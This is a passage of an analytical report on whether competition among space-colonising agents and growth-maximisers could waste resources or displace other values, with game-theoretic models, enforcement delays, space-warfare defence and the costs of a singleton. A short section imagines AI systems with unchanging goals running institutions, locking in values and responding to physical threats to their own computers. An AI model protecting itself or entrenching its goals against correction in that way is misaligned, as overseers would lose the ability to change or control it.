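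Greenblatt thought a very wasteful race was possible but unlikely, and that the likely competitors could easily negotiate to avoid one. Dai replied that strategy-stealing can fail even when negotiation is easy. In his game, nobody takes the risky option and no other result would be better for both players, but the more altruistic player loses. Greenblatt then said that colonists would burn only a small fraction of resources even without negotiating, since a tiny fraction would be enough to launch an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed. He added that he had not looked into this seriously and might be completely wrong.

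Another participant agreed with Greenblatt's guess, because accelerating a ship closer to light speed eventually gains almost nothing. Converting matter into speed also takes time, and the front may be far away by the time colonists in the middle can harvest much energy. Dai accepted that extra speed eventually stops being useful but suggested that colonists could send more colony ships and armed escorts instead. If ships can't travel all the way in one jump and small black holes can quickly turn stars into energy, colonists behind the front would keep finding new targets within range.

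A commenter named Toby, probably the philosopher Toby Ord, once agreed with Hanson that an uncoordinated race would waste most of the galaxy's resources. After looking into the question, he put the probability of this at about 30%. He pointed out that Hanson's papers contain no estimate of the fraction that would be wasted, and that it could be less than a millionth. For example, colonists might use most of the starlight emitted during the race, but that starlight is a tiny part of all the energy in the stars.

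A rough calculation supports him. The Sun radiates about 7 parts in 100 trillion of its mass-energy each year. If colonists captured all the light from similar stars for 100,000 years, roughly as long as light takes to cross the Milky Way, they would use less than a hundred-millionth of the stars' mass-energy. A race could use up most of a galaxy's mass-energy only if colonists could release energy much faster than stars do naturally, so Dai's suggestion about black holes matters.

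The same commenter doubted that colonists could consume stars so quickly. He also thought they could probably reach every star in a galaxy in one or two hops, which would leave little time for selection to produce growth-maximisers. Travel between galaxies worried him somewhat more. He accepted that sending more and more ships to contest each star might be wasteful in a different way, and concluded that nobody has strong arguments for either side.

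### A contest for one galaxy

To explain his intuition, Dai proposed a simple model. Two sides each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Side A spends an amount a from its half on colonisation and side B spends b. Each wins a share of the new galaxy equal to its share of the total spending, so A ends up with

U = (0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

The first term is what A has left of the old galaxy, and the second is what it wins of the new one. Spending a little more gains A new territory at the rate b/(a + b)² and uses up old territory at the rate 1. A does best when these rates are equal, so (a + b)² = b. The two sides are alike, so a = b and each spends 0.25.

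Each side keeps 0.25 of the old galaxy and wins 0.5 of the new one, for a total of 0.75. If they had agreed to share the new galaxy without racing, each would have had 1.0. The race burns half of the old galaxy and doesn't change who gets the new one. Both sides would accept any peaceful division that gave them each more than 0.75.

### Adding a growth-maximiser

Dai's model has no growth-maximiser, so this report extends it to include one. An agent that wants to own as much as possible has the same payoff as everyone else in the model, so it too would spend 0.25. A more dangerous agent cares only about winning new territory and places no value on the resources it uses up to do so. It spends its entire half-galaxy, whatever the other side does.

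The ordinary side's best reply to b = 0.5 satisfies (a + 0.5)² = 0.5, so a ≈ 0.207. The ordinary side then wins about 29% of the new galaxy and ends up with 0.586 in total. The growth-maximiser wins the other 71% and has nothing left of its original half.

The ordinary side could copy its opponent and also spend 0.5. It would then win half of the new galaxy, but it would end up with only 0.5 in total, which is less than the 0.586 it gets by spending less. So although it can copy the growth-maximiser, it does better by its own values if it spends less and lets the growth-maximiser take most of the new territory.

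The model also qualifies Carlsmith's claim that negotiation can't help. A growth-maximiser that wants new territory, but doesn't value racing or burning things for their own sake, expects to win 71% of the second galaxy by racing, so it should accept 75% in exchange for not racing. The ordinary side would then keep its half of the old galaxy and get a quarter of the new one, for a total of 0.75 galaxies. Both sides do better than they would by racing, but the ordinary side still gets less than the 1.0 it could expect from an even split with an opponent like itself. Only a growth-maximiser that values the race or the burning for its own sake has no reason to accept. Even one that only wants territory would be a difficult partner if it planned to spend the half-galaxy it had saved on its next expansion.

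### More galaxies and cheaper speed

In a second original extension, the two sides compete for one new galaxy after another, starting each contest with whatever they have left. The ordinary side chooses its best reply for that contest alone, while the growth-maximiser always spends everything. The table gives holdings in galaxies.

| Contests so far | Each side, if they share peacefully | Each side, if two ordinary sides race | Ordinary side against a growth-maximiser | Growth-maximiser |
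|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.586 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.611 | 0.841 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.25 | 0.618 | 0.917 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 0.620 | 0.999 |

When two ordinary sides compete, they waste half of each new galaxy's resources but keep growing. Against a growth-maximiser, an ordinary side almost stops growing after three contests, because its opponent can spend nearly a whole galaxy's resources to win the next galaxy. The growth-maximiser never accumulates anything. After ten contests, the two have claimed eleven galaxies between them and used up the resources of more than nine.

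Looking further ahead would help the ordinary side only a little. It could spend more in the early contests to leave the growth-maximiser with less for the later ones, but weakening the growth-maximiser always takes at least as many resources as the ordinary side can gain from it later. However many contests there are, the ordinary side's holdings can never exceed ln 2 (about 0.69) of a galaxy.

These results depend heavily on how much extra spending helps. A more general version of the model gives A the share

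share = a^r / (a^r + b^r)

where r measures the return on spending. Dai's model has r = 1, so a side that doubles its spending doubles its odds. With r = 0.1, doubling its spending raises its odds by only 7%. This might be the case if a small fraction of a galaxy were enough to launch plenty of ships at nearly the maximum speed and the rest gained very little.

| Return on spending (r) | Each side's total, if two ordinary sides race | New territory won against a growth-maximiser | Total against a growth-maximiser |
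|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 29% | 0.586 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 32% | 0.709 |
| 0.1 | 0.975 | 43% | 0.901 |

With r = 0.1, the ordinary side spends only about 0.024 of a galaxy on the first contest, a twentieth of what its opponent spends, and still wins 43% of the territory. Repetition now helps it, because it keeps winning about 42% of each new galaxy and saves nearly all of that. After ten contests it owns about 4.5 galaxies, while the growth-maximiser has spent everything except the 58% of a galaxy it won in the last contest.

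Returns could also be higher than in Dai's model. If slightly faster ships nearly always arrive first and there is no practical limit on speed, a small difference in spending can decide the contest. With r = 2, even two ordinary sides would burn everything they started with. Each would end up with only half of the new galaxy, which is no better than if the new galaxy had never existed.

Reducing the resources needed to build each ship would not by itself change these totals. If each ship had the same chance of arriving first, like the lottery tickets in Sandberg's comparison, halving the resources needed per ship would lead both sides to build twice as many and use just as much in total. Racing becomes less wasteful only when additional ships or speed stop improving a side's chances. Greenblatt's argument about speed is therefore incomplete without a similar argument about the number of ships,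 and Dai's reply about colony ships and escorts exploits this gap.

The model also assumes that nobody can take what the ordinary side has saved. If a growth-maximiser could seize settled galaxies as easily as empty ones, the 4.5 galaxies the ordinary side had saved would be the largest supply of fuel within reach.

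## Could coordination or strong defences stop the process?

Agents who want something besides growth could keep their share of the world if everyone had to follow rules that stopped growth-maximisers from expanding. They could also keep what they already hold if it were too well defended to take. Bostrom puts his hope in rules and argues that only a singleton could enforce them for long. Assadi thinks agreement among many powers, or strong defences, might also be enough.

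### Changing what pays

Fitness depends on society as well as nature. Laws, taxes and other people's attitudes affect who can have children or make copies, so a society that changes its rules can change which traits spread. Bostrom denies that this amounts to protecting the weak, because the rules are part of what makes a type weak or strong.

The crudest rule would ban whatever threatens to take over. If digital minds were renting more and more of their abilities from specialised software, a government could forbid it, but everyone would lose the work that the software does best. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their own abilities, so that minds outsource only the tasks where they gain most from it. He would also leave alone many agents that lack human interests. Unconscious robots that owned property, for example, might create so much wealth that conscious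 minds ended up with more in total, despite holding a smaller share.

The tax could be low. Suppose that minds that outsource everything own 90% of a country's wealth and grow it by 10% a year. The other minds own 10% and grow it by 9%, so their share shrinks towards zero. If the government takes 1% of the first group's income and gives it to the second, both groups grow by 9.9% and their shares stay fixed.

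Bostrom doubts that a free market would be enough to support these minds without such a tax. People who value them could pay to support them, and nobody today sees a special need to tax investment so that people will spend more on enjoying themselves. But theft is one of his concerns. Powerful agents might seize what others own in a coup, or influence governments to pass laws in their favour. Their victims could steal too, but would be less productive, so he expects them to lose more property than they gain. Existing property rights also don't cover unclaimed stars.

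A market can't keep values stable, either. If music lovers or their descendants occasionally become growth-maximisers, the number of music lovers will fall unless at least as many agents change in the opposite direction.

Even without theft or drift, people might spend too little on the future they want. Suppose a million people all want minds with rich inner lives to exist in the distant future. Each knows that one contribution will hardly affect the result and spends the money on something else, so those minds disappear. All of them would have preferred a fund that everyone had to pay into.

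### Why a local policy could fail

Suppose the country with the 1% tax has an equally rich neighbour where everyone outsources and nobody pays the tax. The neighbour grows by 10% a year instead of 9.9%, so it owns 99% of their combined wealth after about 5,050 years. Bostrom argues more generally that selection reappears at a higher level, in this case between countries. A country can control which of its residents prosper, but unless its policy also maximises output, it will eventually have to drop the policy or lose out to countries that never adopted it.

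Five thousand years is about as long as recorded history, so a low tax could last a long time among biological humans. It would not last long among digital minds that grew as much in a day as humans do in that time. A government with no neighbours could keep the tax indefinitely, which is why Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution.

Bostrom also considers what might happen if nobody planned a singleton. In a war over resources, coalitions would recruit whoever was useful, so the sides would probably not divide into growth-maximisers and everyone else. Advanced minds might prove that they would never change sides, perhaps by letting their allies scan their minds and control their motives. A music lover who joined the winning coalition on these terms could be safe forever. But the war would waste lives and resources, somebody might use a weapon that killed everyone,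 and the music lover might join the losing side. The victors' permanent alliance would itself be a singleton, so he considers war a wasteful, risky and roundabout way to create one.

A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or a very powerful AI. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2006) adds that one could arise if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, or if everyone adopted a moral code that required them to favour others who followed it. A singleton might enforce only a few basic laws and leave people free to experiment.

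### Three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future

Assadi treats world government as the most obvious way to prevent an evolutionary future. No state has ever ruled the whole world, though the growth of human societies from small bands to superpowers may suggest that a world government comes next. Even one that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time Earth has left. A world government could form by consent, if international bodies gained the power to enforce their decisions, or by conquest. Industrialization raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar acceleration in growth might take a country from 15% to 95%.

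The second condition is strong multilateral coordination, which requires no central authority. Assadi borrows an example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered locations, drew lots for starting places and moved along by one place each day. They monitored one another, so no outside power had to enforce the system.

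States find it harder to trust one another's promises. If two countries agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war, they could avoid fighting by giving that country 60% of the disputed resources. But those resources might make it strong enough to demand the rest. Assadi suggests that each country could deposit money that it would lose if it broke the agreement, or that rivals could jointly build robots to enforce the agreement.

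A 2015 programming contest shows how a jointly built machine could contain a hidden flaw. Entrants wrote software that was supposed to check whether an object was a nuclear weapon, as part of an imaginary disarmament treaty. The winning program looked correct but had a flaw that let it accept objects with very little fissile material, so a country could have handed over fakes and kept its real weapons.

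Advanced AIs might coordinate better if they could show one another their code and bind themselves to keep promises. Assadi is not convinced, because an AI built like today's systems may find its own code as hard to read and edit as people find their brains.

The third condition, a strong defensive advantage, would make agreement unnecessary. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andamans, kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them. Assadi imagines groups that compete hard at first and turn to their other goals once they are equally secure. Strong defences are thus an alternative to Bostrom's singleton. A country that nobody can invade could keep its tax on outsourcing even if its share of the world's wealth fell to 1%.

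### How likely is it that all three will be missing?

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, its probability is at least the probability that all three are absent. Assadi writes this as

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defence | no world government or strong coordination)

where the vertical bar means "given that". He gives no estimates of his own. If each factor is 0.5, the lower bound is 0.5³, or 12.5%. With three equal factors, somebody would have to be about 78% confident in each safeguard to bring the bound down to 1%.

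The safeguards may fail together. If countries don't form a world government because they can't verify one another's promises, treaties will probably fail for the same reason. If this link raises the second factor from 0.5 to 0.8, the bound rises from 12.5% to 20%. These figures assume that humanity neither goes extinct nor loses control to AI first. If there is a 20% chance that one of those happens, the 12.5% bound falls to 10%.

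The premise that only a government, a treaty or strong defences could prevent an evolutionary future is questionable. In Shulman's colonisation race, carrying instructions about what to do later slows a probe by perhaps a trillionth. If preserving values is such a small disadvantage, selection would barely favour agents that give them up. If this has a 30% chance of preventing an evolutionary future when the other three safeguards are absent, the probability of such a future falls from 12.5% to 8.75%.

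If agents could preserve their values using few resources, they could stop drift and prevent most displacement, but they might still use up much of what they owned in a race. They would also have to stop competing at some point to enjoy the rest, and rivals could then attack them. Such preservation is therefore most useful for keeping values intact until strong defences or an agreement make it safe to act on them.

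The bound could also be too low. A world government might have the power to prevent an evolutionary future and fail to use it, and a well-defended society could still change from within. Suppose the chance of an evolutionary future is 20% even when at least one safeguard exists. This adds 17.5 percentage points (20% of 87.5%) from cases the formula leaves out, raising the total from 8.75% to about 26%. The formula is therefore a poor guide to the size of the danger. It works better for Assadi's purpose, which is to show how much confidence someone needs before dismissing the danger.

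### Rules across interstellar distances

A government or treaty that worked on Earth might fail once people lived around other stars. In a 2018 article for Nautilus, the philosopher Phil Torres argues that colonists would split into many species and cultures as they adapted to different environments and redesigned their bodies and minds. These groups would struggle to understand or trust one another. Each would arm itself in case of attack, and its neighbours would see the weapons as a threat. States can break this cycle among their citizens by punishing attackers, but police travelling between stars could take decades to arrive, too late to protect anyone.

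The times in the table start when somebody breaks the rules. News travels home at the speed of light, and enforcers then travel out at 80% of that speed.

| Where somebody breaks the rules | News reaches home after | Enforcers arrive after |
|---|---|---|
| Near Neptune | 4 hours | 9 hours |
| At a star 20 light-years away | 20 years | 45 years |
| 50,000 light-years away in the Milky Way | 50,000 years | 112,500 years |
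| In the Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | 5.6 million years |

If the rule-breakers' economy doubled every 15 years, it would be eight times as large by the time enforcers reached a star 20 light-years away.

Torres also doubts that threats of retaliation would keep the peace. With billions of civilisations, a victim might not know whom to punish. Even a peaceful civilisation could have reason to strike first if it feared a neighbour might attack one day.

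The astrobiologist Milan Cirkovic objects, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), that Torres treats very different distances alike. In his view, delays inside the Solar System are trivial, and delays of years or decades between nearby stars are comparable to those that ancient empires coped with, especially if people live much longer than they do now. Only delays of thousands of years or more would have at least some of the effects that Torres describes. Cirkovic adds that people will probably diversify on Earth as well, where their enemies would be much easier to reach.

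He also expects advanced minds to be more peaceful, because aggression comes from natural selection and they would leave that inheritance behind. This is hard to reconcile with another passage in his article, where he says that an agent that maximises spaceships would quickly defeat one that maximises paperclips, and would be far more likely to fill the universe with its own values. That would be selection for expansion, and it could happen without inherited aggression.

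If distance weakens enforcement, colonists need to agree on rules before they leave. Sandberg doubts that colonisation must waste much, but he still reaches this conclusion because bad ground rules, or none, could lead to major waste. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could send only colonists who fundamentally want to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on. It could postpone wide-ranging colonisation until it knew how to create such colonists, and without rivals it would lose very little by waiting.

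Every group able to launch would have to wait, however. Sandberg's comparison of late, fast ships with early, slow ones also shows how hard it would be to catch a group that broke the agreement. If it leaves d years early at speed v₁, pursuers travelling at v₂ catch up after

L = d / (1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

where L is in light-years and speeds are fractions of light speed. With a ten-year head start, a ship at 80% of light speed gets about 42 light-years before pursuers at 99% catch it. A ship at 99% travels about 1,100 light-years before pursuers at 99.9% catch it, and its crew could found many colonies along the way. Pursuers who can't go any faster never catch up. A government can therefore enforce its rules most easily while its ships are better than anyone else's. This fits Hanson's view that the home system loses its power to punish colonists once growth there slows.

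### Can settled systems defend themselves?

Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably seize a system that somebody else has settled. Defenders able to convert matter into energy could use up everything of value before the invaders took it. But this threat deters attackers only if they believe it, and a society that exists for the sake of its people would destroy what it wanted to protect by carrying it out. Sandberg makes an exception for invaders with goals other than resources. An attacker that only wanted to eliminate a future competitor would achieve its goal even if the defenders destroyed everything.

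Cirkovic points out that attackers would have easier targets than settled systems. Even if colonists had settled 99% of the Milky Way, a billion or more stars would still have no defenders. This argument for the safety of settled systems holds only until every star within reach has an owner.

Beren Millidge considers war between galaxies in his essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, though he warns that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about specific points. A civilisation that controlled an entire galaxy might be able to fire lasers with a combined power of 10^35 watts, enough to blow Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second. Nobody would see the beam coming, but the attackers would have to aim using old information. Light takes 2.5 million years to travel between Andromeda and the Milky Way, so a beam would arrive 5 million years after the light used to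 aim it left the target. A habitat that had changed its velocity by one kilometre per second in the meantime could be about 17 light-years from where the attackers expected.

Fast projectiles could steer towards a moving target, but defenders could see them coming and use lasers to push them slightly off course. Invasion ships must also slow down. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that they can't count on help braking at the destination, so they must carry and accelerate the fuel for it. According to Sandberg's rocket formula, stopping one tonne from 90% of light speed requires a launch mass of about 4.4 tonnes with a perfect rocket and about 240,000 tonnes with a fusion rocket.

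These arguments are weaker at short range. If defenders detect a projectile as soon as the light from its launch reaches them, their warning time is the projectile's travel time minus the light's.

| Projectile's speed (share of light speed) | Warning of an attack from Andromeda | Warning of an attack from 20 light-years away |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 278,000 years | 2.2 years |
| 99% | 25,000 years | 74 days |
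| 99.99% | 250 years | 18 hours |

Lineages that left the same planet would often settle at neighbouring stars, where an attack could arrive within days of the first warning. So even if galaxies are easy to defend against each other, neighbouring star systems may not be.

Safety could also restrict how people live. In Millidge's analysis, the defenders who do best take their stars apart and scatter into billions of mobile habitats on unpredictable orbits. Anyone who stayed on a planet would be an easy target.

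A defensive advantage may not protect a society whose rivals keep growing. Suppose an attacker must spend 100 units of resources to overcome each unit of defence. A society can then hold off an equally rich attacker by spending 1% of its resources on defence. It must spend half if the attacker becomes 50 times as rich, and no amount is enough once the attacker is more than 100 times as rich. A lineage whose share of total resources keeps shrinking could therefore lose its territory too, unless distance stops its rival from concentrating forces.

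Dai and Carlsmith are less sure that defenders have the advantage. Dai's list of neglected problems, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes "likely offense dominance" as a reason to expect less from policies that speed up defensive technology. The one-line entry gives no argument and does not mention space. Carlsmith is struck by how confidently people tell him that space warfare favours defenders. If they are wrong, he says, holding territory could require an arms race against growth-maximisers, who would not want to end it.

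On war between galaxies, Millidge's physical reasoning is stronger evidence than these doubts, which include no calculations. But an invulnerable galaxy would still have Bostrom's problem on a smaller scale, because some of its lineages might outgrow the others, and its government would have to control them across 100,000 light-years.

### Institutions run by AI

If every colony took along a copy of the same AI judge, the copies could enforce the agreed rules without waiting for instructions from home. They would have to keep the same goals for an extremely long time. Assadi, drawing on Finnveden and colleagues' study of lock-in, gives several reasons to think they could.

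He imagines AI systems that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people. They might come to make the most important decisions and enforce the law. If their goals never changed, they might prevent the civilisation's values from changing too. Human values shift partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, but software doesn't have to age, and error correction and stored copies could keep its goals intact. AIs could also respond to physical threats to their computers.

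Assadi would count this as humanity choosing its future if some group of humans had chosen the AIs' goals. But that group could be very small. A dictator could use the same technology to make a personal ideology permanent, and most people might not like the result any more than one produced by competition.

Local judges would also meet cases that nobody had foreseen. Two copies of a judge 50,000 light-years apart would need 100,000 years to exchange a question and an answer, and they might reach opposite decisions long before then. If they never learned anything, they would be more likely to agree, but they might enforce the same mistake forever. If they did learn, they could correct the mistake, but they could also come to interpret the rules differently.

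### The price of control

Even a narrow ban could require very intrusive monitoring. Suppose a singleton forbids only growth-maximisers and one of them escapes notice. If the number of copies doubled every month, there would be about a billion after 30 months. To stop it in time, inspectors might have to watch every computer capable of running a mind.

Carlsmith lists controls that might be necessary, including bans on creating agents with such values and limits on reproduction, space colonisation, military power and technological progress. He compares them to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. Carlsmith warns that people who favour strong control tend to imagine the version they would like best. They might instead get a totalitarian government, or an incompetent one that ended learning and exploration.

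Tyranny could last longer if it covered the whole world. Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state would have no competitors, so it could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind. Its rulers could stay in power by resisting every change, which is simpler than identifying the dangerous ones. There would also be no free country to show them a better way of life.

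Cirkovic objects to control on moral grounds too. He regards the freedom to become different as a right and blames history's greatest atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity. He is answering Torres but thinks much of the argument could also apply to Bostrom's singleton. The objection is weaker against a government that bans only conquest and unlimited copying, since people could still live in very different ways. But the monitoring needed to enforce even those bans would give the government most of what it would need to suppress other differences.

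Bostrom accepts that a singleton could make permanent global oppression more likely, and he leaves open what anyone should do about it now. Assadi thinks encouraging coordination among many powers may be more promising than promoting a world government. He also suspects that any effort to prevent an evolutionary future might achieve little. The danger is greatest if competition shapes history more than people's decisions do, and in that case a decision to stop the competition may have little effect.

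Timing is also a problem, because rules are easiest to enforce before colonists leave, when people know least about the societies that will live under them. Carlsmith finds these trade-offs frightening, but he still believes the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, at least when it involves growth-maximisers.
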